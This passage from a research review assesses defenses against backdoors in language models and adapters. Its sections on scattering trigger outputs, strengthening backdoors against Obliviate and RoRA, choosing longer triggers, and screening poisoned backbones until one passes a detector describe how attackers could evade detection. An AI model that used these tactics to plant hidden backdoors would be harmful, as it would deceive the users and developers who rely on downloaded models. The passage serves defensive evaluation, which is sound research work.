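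All three changes left NeuBA with a weak backdoor. POR's backdoor remained strong only under the change that brought the outputs of different triggers together, so Patronus was tested only against that version. Its reported overall recall was 91.67%, and it found every trigger in several settings.

Retraining the models on the recovered triggers, in a setting where Patronus had missed some, reduced the attack success rate from 62–100% to 1–8% across four tasks and two versions of POR. The reduced rates were close to those of a clean model. This suggests that retraining against some triggers can disable the others as well.

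A user who keeps the backbone frozen can't rely on that and would have to block the listed words instead. The list has a recall of 91.67%, so it omits about one trigger in 12.

The test also did not target Patronus's final check of each candidate word, which may be the defense's weakest part. Bringing different triggers together interferes with the search but not with this check, which examines one word at a time. An attacker could target the check by scattering the outputs for each trigger, because a word passes only if it makes those outputs nearly identical.

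Zhao and colleagues set scattering aside because the backdoor was weak after full fine-tuning. But in tests of LMSanitator, a scattered POR backdoor still had an attack success rate of 78% when the backbone was frozen. Anyone using parameter-efficient tuning would need to know how Patronus performs in that case.

### Strengthening the backdoor and hiding the trigger

Obliviate enlarges the add-on's weights and discourages the model from focusing its attention on a few words. To counter both, Kim and colleagues modified POR by enlarging the backbone's weights and adjusting the attention that triggers receive, so that the backdoor would still work after the defense flattened the attention. The table gives the any-trigger ASR in percent for the smaller RoBERTa on SST-2, before and after the defense.

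| Add-on | Original POR | Modified POR |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 → 5.18 | 97.45 → 5.45 |
| LoRA | 100 → 9.04 | 66.33 → 10.62 |
| Prefix tuning | 100 → 4.64 | 100 → 4.78 |

The modified attack gained at most 1.6 points against the defense. The success rate of its best single trigger after the defense rose somewhat more with LoRA, from 9.07% to 16.08%.

However, the modified backdoor was weaker even without the defense. The average success rate of its triggers was 29.53% with LoRA, compared with 95.06% for the original attack, and 55.80% with adapters, compared with 99.94%. Kim and colleagues report only one version of the attack, on one backbone and one dataset, and they don't test its two changes separately. It is therefore unclear which change weakened the backdoor, or whether milder changes would have kept it strong and evaded the defense more often.

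An attacker might not need to tailor an attack to Obliviate. The original POR attack defeated it in one of Li and colleagues' LoRA retests, and triggers based on sentence structure partly survive it.

Enlarging the backbone's weights should be less useful against RoRA, which enlarges the LoRA update to match. In the linear model behind RoRA, doubling the backbone's weights doubles the scale needed to overcome the backdoor but also doubles the scale that RoRA applies. The attacker would instead have to make the backdoor stronger relative to the rest of the weights. The main experiments in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* don't include an adaptive attack, and the paper leaves comparisons with "more recent adaptive methods" to future work.

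X-GRAAD also relies on the trigger attracting the model's attention. Das and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and controls the training data, including the trigger's design, size and position. But they expect the attacker to choose short, rare words, because people could easily notice longer triggers. An attacker who knew about X-GRAAD might use a longer trigger despite that risk.

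The three task-specific attacks in the paper's main tests all predate the defense. An attack that deliberately reduces the trigger's share of attention would be a more demanding test.

### Preparing the backdoor for later tuning

Obliviate and RoRA both try to make training on clean data overwhelm the backdoor, but an attacker can anticipate that training. PETA, an attack Hong and Wang introduced in 2023, prepares the backdoor with later parameter-efficient tuning in mind. Kim and colleagues cite the PETA paper for the word-trigger attack in their task-specific tests, and Obliviate largely stopped that attack.

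P-Trojan, which uses triggers chosen so that clean training tends to reinforce them, could be a harder case for RoRA. In the analysis in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, RoRA works best when the trigger hardly changes what the LoRA update contributes. If clean training also made the update respond to the trigger, enlarging the update would enlarge that response and might make the backdoor stronger. This is only a prediction from a simplified model, and the paper's main tests don't include such triggers.

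### Evading a confidence filter

PSIM rejects a text if a second add-on, trained on random labels, is too confident about it. Task-agnostic backdoors often get past PSIM without being designed to. An attacker with a task-specific backdoor could try to weaken the trigger so that the add-on is less confident about texts that contain it.

The invented example used earlier to explain PSIM shows why this is difficult. The ordinary model scores "positive" 3.5 points above "negative" for a glowing review, so the trigger must add more than 3.5 points to "negative" to change the label. In the second add-on, "positive" leads by only 0.2 points, so the trigger can add at most about 1.05 points to "negative" while keeping the confidence below a threshold of 70%. The trigger can't do both, so the attacker could change the label only of texts the ordinary model was already unsure about.

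The calculation assumes that the trigger adds the same number of points under both add-ons. An attacker would therefore look for a trigger whose effect depends on what the add-on has learned. That may be hard, because the attacker doesn't control how the user trains either add-on.

Attackers face a similar trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the output when they try to evade MDP, the filter that masks words at random. PromptFix may be easier to evade, because an attacker who knew the usual length of its imitation trigger could choose a longer phrase as the real one.

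### What a convincing test requires

An adaptive test should start with an attack that works well without a defense. Otherwise, a low ASR may show only that the attack was poor, as the modified POR attack with LoRA may have been. The tester should also vary the attack's strength until either the backdoor or the defense fails. The scattering tests are informative because they cover this whole range, while the test that pulled BToP's outputs towards normal stopped when the ASR was still high.

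Attackers can also combine methods. Wei and colleagues tested scattering on the smaller RoBERTa, where LMSanitator's search works well. On the larger RoBERTa, 23% of models with a single PV and a one-word trigger escaped detection without scattering. Using both methods on the larger model might evade detection more often than either result suggests.

Average detection rates can make a defense look stronger than it is, because the attacker chooses which model to release. The attacker can poison several backbones, run the public detector on each and upload one that passes. If 23% of models escape detection, this takes about four attempts on average. Poisoning the larger RoBERTa takes under 70 minutes, so four attempts would take less than five hours. Medium scattering, which is detected 50% of the time, would need only about two attempts.

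The defender can make an attacker's screening of its own models less reliable by changing where the search starts. LMSanitator starts its first round from the first entries in the vocabulary and moves 70 entries along for each new round, so an attacker can predict every starting point. Choosing the starting points at random might catch some models that passed the attacker's own scan. A convincing test would let the attacker screen models first, then run the defense with new random starting points.

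A small sample of models also limits what a test can establish. If a detector finds all 30 backdoored models in a sample, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. That is good enough for a user checking one download, but an attacker who can make dozens of models needs the detector to miss only one of them.

The tester should also report evasion and attack success for the same models, since separate averages can hide whether the models that evade detection are still dangerous. For a PEFT user, the test should keep the backbone frozen, cover the add-on they plan to train, and use settings they would choose without seeing any triggered text. If the defense suppresses the backdoor instead of removing it, the tester should check whether further training brings it back, as happened with some repaired adapters.

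A defense is also tested better when outsiders design the attack. The developers know the defense's weak points, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack once it has failed. An outside team would have more reason to continue, and could start with the combinations the developers left out.
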